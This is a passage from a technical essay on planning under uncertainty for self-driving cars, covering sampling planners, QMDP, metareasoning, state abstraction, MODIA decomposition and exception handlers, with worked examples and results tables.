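Other researchers have looked for properties that make a POMDP easier to solve. David Hsu, Wee Sun Lee and Nan Rong showed in 2007 that an approximate planner can finish in time polynomial in the model's covering number, which is the number of points needed so that every belief the system can reach is close to one of them. In the tall-van example, the belief is a single probability, and every possible value is within 0.01 of one of 50 evenly spaced points. If ten such facts are hidden and independent of each other, the same accuracy requires 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, points. The covering number is small when few things are uncertain at once, which is often true on a quiet street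 but not at a crowded junction with several blocked views.

Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi found another favourable case in 2022. They assume that, at every step, two clearly different beliefs lead to clearly different probabilities of what the sensors will report. Old information then quickly loses its value, and a nearly optimal policy can be based on only a short window of recent actions and observations. A planner can find such a policy in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The time still depends on the number of states, so it rises steeply as designers add state factors.

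Their assumption fails while the car stays behind the tall van, because the sensors report the same thing whether the hidden lane is open or closed. Roads have many such blind spots, often where a cautious action matters most.

### Hazards missing from the sample

DESPOT's guarantee concerns the average reward over all possible futures. A rare but very costly hazard can have a large effect on that average and still be absent from the sample. If the probability of the hazard is 1 in 10,000, the probability that none of 500 sampled futures contains it is

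$$0.9999^{500} \approx 0.95$$

In 95% of its plans, the planner chooses as if the hazard could not happen. It would need to sample about 30,000 futures to have a 95% chance of including the hazard at least once.

As an invented example, suppose that pulling out past a delivery van is worth 4 units more than waiting, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a child runs out from behind the van, which carries a penalty of 100,000 units. The expected penalty is 10 units, so the car should wait. If the planner estimates this penalty by sampling 500 possible futures, its estimate is correct on average, but it usually makes the wrong choice. In 95% of its plans, no child appears in the sample, so it decides to pass. In the other 5%, at least one sampled future contains a child, so the estimated penalty is at least 200 units and the planner waits.

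Sampling more futures reduces the error slowly. The standard error of the estimated penalty is about 45 with 500 futures, and reducing it to 1 would take a million. Replanning also helps a little. A car that makes three plans a second samples 15,000 futures in ten seconds, and the probability that the child appears in none of them is 22%. But the planner draws a new sample for each plan, so a child who appears in one sample is usually absent from the next.

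Importance sampling is a better remedy. The planner samples the hazard more often than its true probability, then reduces the weight of those futures in the average by multiplying each by the true probability divided by the sampling probability. If the planner puts the child in 10% of its futures, about 50 of the 500 contain one, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. The estimated penalty is then 50 × 0.001 × 100,000 / 500 = 10, the correct value. The standard error falls from 45 to about 1.3 without any extra futures, and the probability that none of the futures includes the child is negligible.

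Importance sampling works only if the model contains the hazard. If the model gives the child a probability of zero, the weight is also zero, and the simulator cannot produce the child. The designers also have to choose which hazards to draw more often, either directly or through a rule. The method therefore helps with hazards they listed but considered unlikely, but not with ones they never thought of. Even the listed hazards can be too numerous for the sample. If surprises have a heavy tail and the model includes a thousand rare hazards, 500 futures are too few to include each one separately.

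### Driving through a crowd in simulation

Cai and Hsu tested a sampling planner in dense traffic. Their simulated car has to cross Meskel Square, a large junction in Addis Ababa, among 110 trucks, buses, cars, motorcycles and pedestrians, many of them aggressive. The planner tracks up to 20 of them within 50 metres. It can measure their positions and speeds, but has to infer each one's intended route and whether it is paying attention. At each decision the car can keep its lane or move left or right, and speed up, slow down or hold its speed, which gives nine actions. The planner has 0.3 seconds to choose, and the car's top speed is 6 metres per second, about 22 km/h.

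LeTS-Drive adds two neural networks to HyP-DESPOT. One suggests which actions to search first. The other estimates the value of a situation, so that the search can stop early and use the estimate instead of searching further ahead. In the example with 5 actions and 500 futures, stopping after four decisions instead of eight reduces the tree from 200 million branches to 312,500. The networks learn from the planner's decisions, and the improved networks then guide the planner. Training took about 20 hours.

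A learned estimate can be badly wrong, so the planner limits it to the range between the pessimistic and optimistic estimates, replacing any value outside that range with the nearer of the two. In tests without this limit, the planner became overconfident, seldom slowed down, and had more near misses throughout training. With the limit, LeTS-Drive keeps HyP-DESPOT's guarantee, which again holds only if planning time is unlimited.

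The researchers counted a near miss whenever a collision was less than 0.33 seconds away. This table shows the results of more than 1,000 test runs with new crowds at the same junction. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the car makes three steps a second.

| Planner | Steps with a near miss | Average speed (m/s) | Near-miss steps per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyP-DESPOT alone | 1.00% | 3.53 | 8.5 |
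| Networks trained once on HyP-DESPOT's decisions | 0.85% | 3.16 | 8.1 |
| Networks that keep learning from the guided planner | 0.57% | 2.74 | 6.2 |
| The same, with one network learning from rewards in the simulator | 0.66% | 3.00 | 6.6 |

Continued learning cut the share of steps with a near miss by 43%, but the car also drove 22% more slowly, so near-miss steps per kilometre fell by about 27%. The improvement carried over to a junction in Shanghai and a highway in Singapore that were not used in training. A rate of six near-miss steps per kilometre is still far from a safety guarantee, although the simulated traffic is much more chaotic than traffic on most streets.

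Cai and Hsu also varied the number of road users from 44 to 110. HyP-DESPOT's results steadily worsened as the crowd grew, while LeTS-Drive's near-miss rate stayed lower and its advantage widened. The formula for sparse sampling omits this effect because it covers only the number of simulator runs, and each run takes longer when there are more road users to move. More road users also produce more possible observations, so simulations are spread over more branches. A larger model can therefore leave a sampling planner too little time to plan well before a fixed deadline, even though the planner never lists the states.

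*SUMMIT* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes the test's simulator, which moves its traffic with a motion model called GAMMA. LeTS-Drive uses the same model to predict attentive road users, so simulated traffic will surprise it less often than real traffic would, even though Luo and colleagues checked GAMMA's predictions against recordings of real traffic. Cai and Hsu name model errors as a limitation and leave the gap between simulation and reality to later work.

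### Sixty-four futures in 14 milliseconds

*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plans city driving fast enough that the deadline is hardly a constraint. It samples 64 futures and divides them among eight processor cores. Each core arranges its data so that a single instruction works on eight futures at once. As a result, Vec-QMDP builds its search trees about 155 times as fast as HyP-DESPOT on the same processor.

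They tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city traffic. Each test lasts 15 simulated seconds. In some tests the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in others they react to the car. The scores below, out of 100, cover the 272 hardest scenes and combine safety, progress and obedience to traffic rules.

| Planner | Planning time | Score, traffic reacts | Score, traffic repeats the recording |
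|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Drive (one processor core) | 503 ms | 83.07 | 81.22 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 259 ms | 82.83 | 81.82 |
| Vec-QMDP | 14 ms | 84.23 | 82.84 |
| Replay of the human driver | none | 68.80 | 85.96 |

The human driver's replay scores poorly when traffic reacts because a recording can't respond to changes. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 19 centimetres in the 14 milliseconds Vec-QMDP takes to plan, compared with 3.6 metres in the 259 milliseconds HyP-DESPOT takes. Vec-QMDP also needs a separate neural network to predict what other road users will do, which brings the total to 65 milliseconds, or 90 centimetres of travel.

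When Jin and colleagues allowed up to 100 milliseconds for planning, scores stopped improving after about 14 milliseconds. This is good evidence against the broad claim that approximate planning can't keep up in real time, since a modern processor is more than fast enough for this model. However, the model is small, mostly because its designers left things out.

The car chooses among nine two-second macro-actions. It can follow one of three paths, such as its own lane or a neighbouring one, and on each path it can keep to the middle or shift a metre to either side. A standard car-following formula sets its speed. Over an eight-second horizon, the planner makes four decisions in a row, which gives only 9⁴ = 6,561 sequences to consider in each future. The macro-actions don't include reversing into a driveway or asking a remote assistant for help.

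An eight-second planning horizon is long enough to avoid most collisions but too short to judge choices whose effects take longer to appear. In the earlier garbage-truck example, waiting scored better than a detour until the planner looked eight decisions ahead, so a planner that looked only four ahead would keep waiting. The search also assumes that other road users follow fixed predicted paths within each sampled future, so it can't represent a driver who makes room because the car has started to merge.

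The largest omission comes from an approximation called QMDP, which Michael Littman, Anthony Cassandra and Leslie Kaelbling introduced in 1995. The planner assumes that it is uncertain about the state now but will know everything after its next action. It can then solve each future separately as an MDP and average the results:

$$Q(b,a) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R(s_k,a) + \gamma V_k(s'_k)\Big]$$

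Here *s*ₖ is the starting state in future *k*, *s′*ₖ is the state after action *a*, and *V*ₖ is the best total the car could then achieve if it knew how that future would unfold. After the first action, the futures no longer depend on each other, so Vec-QMDP can divide them efficiently among processor cores.

In the tall van example, QMDP ignores the value of gathering information. After the first "clear" report, with two decisions left, edging forward is worth about 2.9 because of the information it brings, while stopping brings none and is worth −2. QMDP assumes that the state of the lane will be known after the next action, whatever that action is, so edging and stopping both appear to be worth about 7.5. Edging then has no apparent advantage, and because QMDP repeats this assumption at every step, the car could wait behind the van indefinitely.

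Jin and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP can't fully plan to gather information, and they tested a partial remedy: giving Vec-QMDP a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. On RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting, Vec-QMDP with the bonus scored 16.8 in 4.2 milliseconds, while DESPOT scored 13.4 in 661 milliseconds. The bonus is still a substitute for real planning about information, and a designer has to decide how large it should be for creeping forward at a blind junction.

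Vec-QMDP uses importance sampling, but only to refine the exact path after the search has chosen a sequence of macro-actions. It identifies road users whose predicted paths cross the car's own and draws more futures in which they behave dangerously. The search itself uses 64 ordinary samples, and in 99.4% of plans none of them contains a hazard of probability 1 in 10,000. Jin and colleagues write that the planner can detect unlikely, high-risk events such as aggressive cut-ins. That is believable for an event with a probability of 5%, which would be absent from all 64 futures only about 4% of the time.

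On the hard scenes with recorded traffic, Vec-QMDP scored 96.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault. If each such collision scored zero, it caused collisions in about nine of the 272 scenes. Since more planning time didn't improve the overall score, the remaining failures probably come more from the predictions, the available actions and the approximation than from the deadline.

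### A planner with the wrong model

In most of these tests, the planner's model is at least close to the simulated world. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, measured how a planner performs when its model is less accurate. Their simulated car enters a four-lane freeway in the rightmost lane and has to reach the leftmost within 1,000 metres. Other drivers differ in traits the car can't observe directly, such as their preferred speed, the gap they leave and how politely they treat other cars. Timid drivers keep a two-second gap and aggressive drivers a one-second gap.

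The researchers compared planners that handle these hidden traits in different ways:

- One assumes that every driver is normal.
- One treats each driver's traits as random at every step, so it never learns anything about a particular driver.
- One estimates each driver's traits and plans as if the average estimate were correct.
- One uses QMDP.
- One uses POMCPOW, a variant of POMCP for continuous quantities such as speed, which keeps track of uncertainty throughout the search.

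All the planners ran the same number of simulations at each step. The planner that assumed normal drivers usually reached its lane but caused many unsafe situations. The planner that never learned was safe but reached its lane at most 80% of the time. Compared with these two, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

POMCPOW's advantage over the simpler planners depended on how strongly drivers' traits were correlated. When someone who drove fast also followed closely and rarely gave way, the car could infer the other traits from speed alone, and QMDP and even the average estimate did about as well as POMCPOW. When the traits were unrelated, POMCPOW clearly outperformed QMDP, which clearly outperformed the average estimate. QMDP's optimism about what the car will learn is therefore harmless when the car would learn the important facts anyway.

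The researchers then kept the planner's assumptions about drivers fixed while changing the simulated traffic so that those assumptions were wrong. First, they widened the range of driver traits by up to a factor of two. At the widest setting, some drivers left a gap of only half a second, which the planner's model didn't allow for, and its results became significantly worse. When they narrowed the range instead, making drivers more alike than the model assumed, the results barely changed. A wrong assumption about how the traits were correlated also did little harm.

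Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that designers should assume a wider range of behaviour than they expect to see. This is useful advice, and their test shows that a planner can tolerate wrong numbers in a hand-built model. But every driver in the test followed the same two formulas for speed and lane changes, so the test did not include behaviour missing from the model, such as a driver stopping on the freeway to reverse to a missed exit.

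The study also can't show how often a wrong model leads to a crash, because the researchers removed any action that would cause one and the simulated drivers always braked in time. Instead, they counted hard braking and very slow driving as unsafe. They justify this on the grounds that a real car would probably have a separate system to prevent crashes, similar to the emergency brake that Uber switched off in Tempe.

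### Deciding how long to think

A planner with a fixed time limit spends as long planning on an empty road as at a crowded junction. Metareasoning means choosing how long to plan by weighing the downsides of more planning against the better decision it might produce. Lin and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. More planning would improve the rover's choice of action, but it uses power, and if it takes too long, the storm may damage the rover before it acts.

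The rover's choice between planning further and acting can be modeled as a second MDP. Its state combines the state of the world with the state of the planner's computation, and at every step the rover either continues planning or carries out the best action it has found so far. Solving this second MDP is at most polynomially harder than solving the original one, but that still means deciding how long to plan can take longer than planning. The rover would then need to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

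Lin and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. The planner estimates whether one more step of computation is worthwhile, assuming it acts straight afterwards. Suppose each step adds 1 to the total loss, and the current plan has an expected loss of 30. If one more step should bring the plan's expected loss down to 28, the step is worthwhile. But if the first two steps would change nothing and the third would bring it down to 20, the planner stops at once and misses a net reduction of 7.

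Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, trained a neural network to avoid this mistake. The network learns from thousands of practice problems how a particular planner's results tend to improve, then decides when to stop planning and carry out the plan. They tested it on 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated worlds, a race track and a search for undersea treasure. The network stopped earlier when the penalty for planning was high, and its total penalty was lower than that of methods that judged when to stop from an estimate of the current plan's quality. One of those methods measured the quality accurately at every step, but this raised the penalty for planning by 50% to 100%, so it learned to stop almost immediately.

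That network decides only once when to stop planning and start moving. The method that Budd and colleagues published in 2026 lets a robot return to planning along the way, so the robot also learns where to plan. In one test, a robot had to cross an area with patches of radiation while keeping its total exposure low. The trained robot planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation, and planned for longer there. It stopped to plan only once more in a journey of 80 steps.

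Even a perfect plan involves some radiation exposure, so the researchers measured how much each method added to that minimum. The shortcut that looks one step ahead added 2.4 times as much as the new method, and the 2024 approach, which plans only at the start, added 2.9 times as much. In another test, a closer finish line might be blocked. The new method planned a simple route to the possible obstacle and worked out the longer route only if the obstacle was there. In that test, the other two methods added only 37% and 30% more exposure than the new one.

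A self-driving car could use the same idea by planning its way through a complicated junction while waiting at the lights, instead of in the middle of traffic. It could also put off planning for a blocked street until it can see whether the street is blocked. Both would reduce the harm done by a deadline without requiring a faster processor.

But the 2026 method assumes the planner has a perfect model of its surroundings, and Budd and colleagues write that metareasoning with an uncertain model remains largely an open problem. The method also needs practice problems that represent what the system will encounter. Ten thousand were enough for the radiation test, where a program could generate as many as the researchers wanted. On a road, the emergencies in which an extra second of planning does the most harm would also be the hardest for a designer to include.

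## Shrinking the model by abstraction and decomposition

Sampling and metareasoning limit computation but leave the model unchanged. Designers can also shrink the model, either by merging states that differ only in detail (abstraction) or by replacing one large model with several small ones that each cover part of the situation (decomposition). Both methods deprive the planner of some information, and the result is safe only if the car's decisions don't require that information.

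### Merging states

Suppose a model records whether the van ahead is white or brown, but the colour affects neither the rewards nor what happens next. The designers can merge each white state with its brown counterpart, which halves the number of states without changing the best policy. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) notes that researchers have found conditions under which merging causes no error, and others under which behaviour stays close to optimal.

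Formally, an abstraction is a function φ that maps each detailed state *s* to a merged state *s̄*. The merged states need rewards and transition probabilities of their own. To calculate them, the designers give each detailed state a weight ψ(*s*), which is the assumed probability that the system is in *s* when all it knows is the merged state. The new values are weighted averages:

$$\bar R(\bar s,a)=\sum_{s\in\bar s}\psi(s)\,R(s,a) \qquad\qquad \bar T(\bar s,a,\bar s')=\sum_{s\in\bar s}\psi(s)\sum_{s'\in\bar s'}T(s,a,s')$$

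Averaging states can hide a hazard. Suppose the detailed model has two states for a car behind a parked van: one where nobody is near the van, and one where a person is about to step out from in front of it. The designers merge them into a single "parked van" state and give the dangerous one a weight of 2% because people rarely step out. The rewards are again invented.

| Action | Nobody near the van | Person about to step out | Merged state |
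|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | −200 | 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The policy for the merged state is to pass, so the car passes even when its camera has a clear view of the person. As *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, a planner treats all the detailed states inside a merged state identically. The abstraction therefore discards information the car has, whereas in the earlier tall-van example the car lacked information about the left lane.

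Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem, because above about 5.2% the policy switches to waiting, and the car then waits behind every parked van, even those with nobody near them. Merging also breaks the Markov assumption. If the camera saw the person a second ago, they are probably still there, but the merged model goes back to 2% at every step.

Designers can avoid this mistake by merging only states that are similar enough. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) analyses four tests of similarity. One compares the states' rewards and transition probabilities. Another compares the best total reward the system can expect after each action, and the other two convert those totals into probabilities before comparing them. A tolerance ε sets the largest acceptable difference, so a larger ε allows a smaller model. For each test, the paper bounds how much expected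 reward the merged policy can lose. Any sensible ε would keep the two van states apart, since their rewards for passing differ by 210.

However, a limit on lost reward can still allow serious harm. If every action the car takes is worth at most 0.1 less than the best one, its total loss is at most 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.95. A loss of 2 could come from a slightly slower trip every time, or from a 1% chance of an accident with a penalty of 200.

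### Expanding only the region ahead

A car doesn't need every detail of a distant street until it gets there. In 2021, Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, in *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions*, proposed a model that has detailed states near the system and merged states everywhere else. They call it a partially abstract MDP, and it works like this:

1. Before the task starts, the planner solves the fully merged model. It gives each detailed state the action of its merged state as a default.
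2. When the system enters a merged state for the first time, the planner expands that state into its detailed states. It may also expand a few others that look important.
3. The planner solves the resulting mixture of detailed and merged states.
4. It replaces the default actions with the new ones, but only inside the merged state that the system has just entered.
5. The system follows these actions until it enters another merged state it hasn't visited, and the planner goes back to step 2.

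The distant merged states stay in the model, so a plan for the nearby region still roughly accounts for what lies beyond it. When the car in the example reaches the van, the planner expands "parked van" and chooses to pass if nobody is there and to wait if a person is about to step out. But if the planner runs out of time in step 3, the system keeps the default, which here is to pass.

Nashed and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite that photographs points of interest on the ground. At each step the satellite moves east, and it can turn its camera north or south, take a photo, or do nothing. A photo earns a reward only at a point of interest, and the reward depends on the weather there, which changes at random among four levels. The abstraction merges blocks of three by three map cells and pairs of weather levels. These are four of the twelve versions they tried:

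| Map cells | Points of interest | Detailed states | Merged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 3 | 2 | 288 | 8 |
| 12 × 6 | 4 | 18,432 | 128 |
| 24 × 12 | 4 | 73,728 | 512 |
| 24 × 18 | 4 | 110,592 | 768 |

In the largest version, each merged state contains 3 × 3 × 2⁴ = 144 detailed states. Expanding one merged state gives a model with 767 + 144 = 911 states, less than 1% of the original number.

The researchers compared three strategies for choosing what to expand. The naive strategy expands only the merged state the satellite has just entered. The greedy strategy also expands neighbouring merged states that contain a point of interest. The proactive strategy looks for points of interest up to two merged states away and expands the area in between as well.

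Each trial lasted 5,000 steps. The method cut planning time by several orders of magnitude on the large problems, although the researchers had to project the time for detailed models too large to solve. In an example with 45,927 detailed states, each new plan along the orbit took 0.1% to 0.3% of the time needed to solve the detailed model. The satellite's total reward was close to the optimum on average, and the greedy and proactive strategies rarely did much worse. The researchers suspect that the remaining variation depends on how well a strategy suits the arrangement of the points.

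These are good results for a satellite, but a satellite that misses a photo loses only that photo. A car that enters a narrow street before the planner has expanded it may be unable to turn round. The greedy and proactive strategies look ahead for places with rewards, but a car would need a strategy that looks for possible penalties, so the merged model would have to include some information about where those are. The largest satellite problem is also small compared with the 1.92 million states of the combined driving model with three kinds of obstacle.

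Nashed and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the policy's value, under two conditions. First, the detailed states within each merged state must have rewards that differ by at most ε, and their probabilities of moving to any other merged state must also differ by at most ε. Second, the planner must treat every merged reward and probability as a range and plan for the worst values in it. A block of nine cells with one point of interest meets the first condition only if ε is as large as the reward for a photo, which makes the bound very weak. The proof therefore doesn't explain the satellite's near-optimal rewards, which are an experimental finding.

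What is best to expand depends on the problem and on how urgent the decision is. Nashed and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to make this choice while the system runs. Its inputs are quick summaries of where the rewards are and how the states connect, and its training objective accounts for plans losing value over time. On a standard benchmark, it did better than several simpler methods and a strong hand-written rule.

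### One small model for each road user

At an intersection, a car may have to deal with any number of vehicles and pedestrians at once. In *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017) give each vehicle and pedestrian a separate model. They call this method MODIA ("multiple online decision-components with interacting actions").

Before the car sets off, a planner solves one small POMDP for each type of road user and intersection. When the car meets another vehicle, it starts a copy of the matching POMDP. This copy, called a component, keeps a belief about that one vehicle and looks up a recommended action: stop, edge forward or go. The car takes the most cautious action that any component recommends, so it stops if even one recommends stopping. Every component then updates its belief using the action the car actually took.

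The POMDP for another vehicle has six factors: the positions of the car and the other vehicle (five values each), whether each has been in its position for a short or a long time, whether the other vehicle is blocking the way, and which vehicle has priority. This gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states, and a modest computer can solve the model in less than a minute.

Three other vehicles need three copies, with 1,200 states in total, and ten need 4,000. A joint model would have 640,000 states for three vehicles and about 10¹⁷ for ten. Planning work grows less than linearly with the number of vehicles, because copies of the same type share a policy that the planner has already computed. Each additional vehicle requires only one more belief update and one more lookup.

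Wray and colleagues justify the cautious rule with a measure called regret. A component's regret is the expected total reward of the action it recommends, minus that of the action the car takes:

$$\text{total regret}=\sum_i \Big[Q_i(b_i,a_i^*)-Q_i(b_i,a)\Big]$$

Here *b*ᵢ is the belief of component *i*, *a*ᵢ* is its recommendation, *a* is the car's action, and *Q*ᵢ is the expected total reward according to that component's model. Suppose the regret is 1 for stopping when a component recommends going and 200 for going when it recommends stopping. If two components recommend stopping and one recommends going, the total regret is 1 for stopping and 400 for going.

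The researchers prove that the cautious rule always gives the lowest total regret at each step if two conditions hold. Being more cautious than a component recommends must never raise that component's expected reward, and being less cautious must carry a large enough penalty. The proof covers one step at a time. *Q*ᵢ also assumes that the car will follow component *i* from the next step on, which it won't do if other components keep recommending more caution.

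Simulations at six intersections compared MODIA with two simpler cars, both of which obey traffic law. One ignores all other road users, and the other waits until they are all more than 15 metres from the intersection. The table shows how many seconds each car took to get through.

| Scenario | Vehicles | Pedestrians or cyclists | MODIA | Car that ignores others | Car that waits for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
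| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0 | 1 | 21.1 | 16.7 | 30.1 |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 37.1 |
| Walking and running pedestrians | 1 | 2 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Several vehicles | 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Bicycle crossing | 0 | 1 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 19.8 |
| Jaywalker | 0 | 1 | 17.7 | 14.4 | 24.3 |

The scenarios contained eight potential incidents. MODIA avoided all of them, and the car that ignored others avoided none. MODIA took 18.4 seconds on average, compared with 25.9 for the car that waited for everyone. Its advantage was smallest, at 1.9 seconds, in the scenario with two vehicles. No scenario had more than three other road users, so the tests are evidence that the method handles ordinary intersections, but not that it handles crowded ones.

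MODIA also ran on a prototype car that drove on public roads. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) added learning to MODIA so that the model for each type of decision adapts as the car gains experience.

### When separate models miss something

A car that follows the most cautious recommendation from its components can still be too bold if each component accounts for only a small part of the risk. Suppose ten pedestrians stand at the kerb, each with an independent 2% chance of stepping out, and each component considers one of them. Driving past safely has a reward of 10, a collision −200 and waiting −1. For each component, going is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8, so all ten recommend going. But the chance that at least one pedestrian steps out is about 18%, which makes going worth about −28, so the car should wait.

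Separate components can also miss an interaction between two road users. In a hypothetical case, a truck approaches from the side while a pedestrian waits for it to pass. The truck slows to let the car through, so its component recommends going. The pedestrian's component also recommends going, because people standing still at this kind of kerb step out only 1% of the time. But this pedestrian was waiting only for the truck, and once the truck slows, the chance of stepping out rises to 50%. Neither component has a factor for the other road user. Cruise's software had the same kind of gap for the Nissan and the pedestrian in San Francisco.

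In other situations the cautious rule can leave the car stuck. MODIA does provide for gridlock between two vehicles. Its POMDP has a dead-end state in which the car and another vehicle block each other inside the intersection, and the policy tries to avoid it. But suppose the car is in the middle of an intersection, about to leave by a road on the far side. An oncoming truck on that road has stopped on its half of the crosswalk because the car is in its path. A pedestrian on the truck's side wants to cross but can't get past the truck. The truck's component recommends going, to clear the way, while the pedestrian's component recommends stopping, because someone is about to cross. The car stops, so the truck can't leave and the pedestrian can't cross. At the next step nothing has changed, so the components recommend the same actions again. A joint model could represent that the truck is holding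 the pedestrian back, and the car would drive on.

### Combining values instead of recommendations

*Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, 2018) solves several small POMDPs and combines their expected rewards for each action before the car chooses. This keeps information about the expected risk of each action, which a recommendation such as "go" leaves out.

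Adding the rewards could solve the problem of the ten pedestrians. If each small model contributes only the expected loss from its own pedestrian, 0.02 × 210 = 4.2, then going is worth 10 − 42 = −32 and the car waits. But the designers have to count the reward for progress only once. If all ten models include it, going totals 58 and waiting totals −10, so the car goes.

Each of Bouton's small models includes the car and two other road users, so it can represent those two interacting or one hiding the other from view. The truck and the waiting pedestrian could then share a model. If the planner considers every pair, it needs 45 small models for ten other road users and 190 for twenty. This is more than MODIA needs but far fewer than exponential growth would produce. No single model can represent an interaction among three others, such as the oncoming traffic, the pedestrian and the Nissan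 in San Francisco.

The combined policy did better than rule-based methods, but Bouton acknowledges that splitting the problem sacrifices optimality. He trained a neural network to correct the combined values and recover some of the loss. In a simulation of a crosswalk with blocked views, the correction reduced collisions and made the car's movements more efficient. Learning only the correction also took much less trial and error than learning the values from scratch. The network can learn only from interactions in its simulator, so a designer must put the pedestrian's reaction to the truck there too.

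Faster planners have since weakened the case for splitting the model. In 2017, Wray and colleagues called single all-purpose POMDPs "unequivocally intractable". That is a fair description of solving one in advance for every belief, but online planners such as Cai and Hsu's can now handle a crowd of road users in one model within a fraction of a second. Designers who want to keep interactions in the model therefore have more choice now.

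### Types that the designers left out

MODIA's designers need to know which types of road user the car will meet, though not how many or when, because they fix the list of POMDPs before the car sets off. If something on the road matches none of these POMDPs, no component starts for it, so it has no influence on the car's action. If there are no components at all, the car takes a default action that the designers chose, which on an open road would presumably be to go.

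MODIA would also have trouble with an object that the software keeps reclassifying, because each component starts from a standard belief for its type. If perception had switched between vehicle and bicycle, as it did in Tempe, MODIA would have had to replace the component each time. The new component would have started without the old one's evidence, unless the designers had found a way to carry it over.

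Partial abstraction depends on the designers' foresight in the same way. Expanding "parked van" reveals the person about to step out only because someone included that person in the detailed model. If the model doesn't contain the person, expanding "parked van" adds states, but the car still passes the van.

A more general description can shorten the list of types. Bouton describes each road user or obstacle by its position, heading, velocity and shape, so a sofa, a ladder and a mattress don't each need their own type. He also argues that with planning, designers don't have to choose the behaviour for every possible situation by hand. This saves a lot of work, but those four properties can't represent the fact that a construction worker's stop sign applies until the worker turns it round.

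Decomposition also greatly reduces the computation needed to add a scenario that somebody has thought of. Each model takes less than a minute to solve, so a planner could solve models for a hundred types in under two hours. Designers therefore have little reason to leave out a known hazard to save computation. Interactions take more work because someone still has to decide which pairs of types need their own model and then write it.

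For scenarios that still fall outside the model, Svegliato and colleagues, who include Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein, add separate exception handlers.

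## Detecting and handling situations outside the model

Designers can accept that their model is incomplete and build a system that detects when the model no longer fits the situation, then switches to a fallback or requests human help. Such a system can still fail if it does not detect the exception, if the fallback is dangerous in that situation, or if the people who would help are busy.

### A belief over exceptions

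Svegliato and colleagues call their design an introspective autonomous system. Their car has a main process, which plans the route and assumes the road is clear. It also has automated handlers for static, dynamic and erratic obstacles, each with its own version of the forty-state model. Another handler passes control to the driver and is the default for any exception without its own handler.

A small POMDP decides which process to run:

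1. The car keeps a belief over four possibilities: no obstacle, or an obstacle of one of the three types.
2. If "no obstacle" is likely enough, the main process runs for a fixed time. If one type of obstacle is likely enough, its handler runs until it finishes. If the belief is too spread out, the car can wait or edge forward to learn more, or ask the driver to take over.
3. The process that ran returns a signal, such as "success", "still blocked" or "obstacle moving".
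4. The car updates its belief by Bayes' rule and goes back to step 2.

In this example with invented numbers, the car initially assigns a 90% probability to the road being clear. The main process then signals "blocked", which it does 90% of the time when there is an obstacle of any type and 5% of the time when there is none. The car waits a moment and detects an object that hasn't moved. The probability of that observation is 90% for a static obstacle, 40% for a dynamic one, 20% for an erratic one and 2% for a clear road.

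| Belief | No obstacle | Static | Dynamic | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| After "blocked" | 33% | 27% | 20% | 20% |
| After the object stays still | 2% | 65% | 22% | 11% |

The POMDP stays small because it leaves out the inner workings of each process and uses only a summary: where the process is likely to leave the car, which exception is likely to remain, its expected cost, and which signals it is likely to return. One handler could be a planner and another a set of rules from an expert, and the designers could replace either without rewriting the rest. The researchers also advise designers to write handlers for broad classes of obstacles.

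### Twelve obstacles on one route

The experiment compared five versions of the car on a route with three static, three dynamic and three erratic obstacles, plus three unrecognised ones that only the driver could handle. An incident is an exception that leads to a collision or leaves the car waiting forever.

| Available handlers | Incidents | Share of time driven autonomously | Transfers to the driver | Route time (s) |
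|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 |
| Driver, static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 |
| Driver, static, dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 |
| Driver and all three types | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 |

The twelve incidents in the top row are weak evidence about ordinary self-driving cars, because the car in that row has only a route planner that plans as if there were no obstacles.

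Automated handlers saved time mainly by making transfers of control unnecessary. An obstacle takes 12 to 15 seconds to deal with, but Svegliato and colleagues also allowed 8 seconds for a safe transfer, and the totals in the table are consistent with 8 seconds in each direction. At that rate, nine fewer transfers would save 144 seconds, nearly all of the 150.7-second difference between the slowest and fastest versions.

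The 84.3% figure depends on which obstacles the researchers put on the route. If all twelve had been unrecognised, the driver would have had to take over twelve times, however many automated handlers the car had. On a real road, the complete system also dealt with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. These encounters show that the design can run on a vehicle, but three are too few to estimate how often it fails.

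### What the robustness theorem assumes

The same paper proves that the car is "robust", by which it means that for every exception in the model's list, in every state, some handler is guaranteed to deal with it. The list contains the three types of obstacle, and the claim covers only obstacles that the car can detect and identify.

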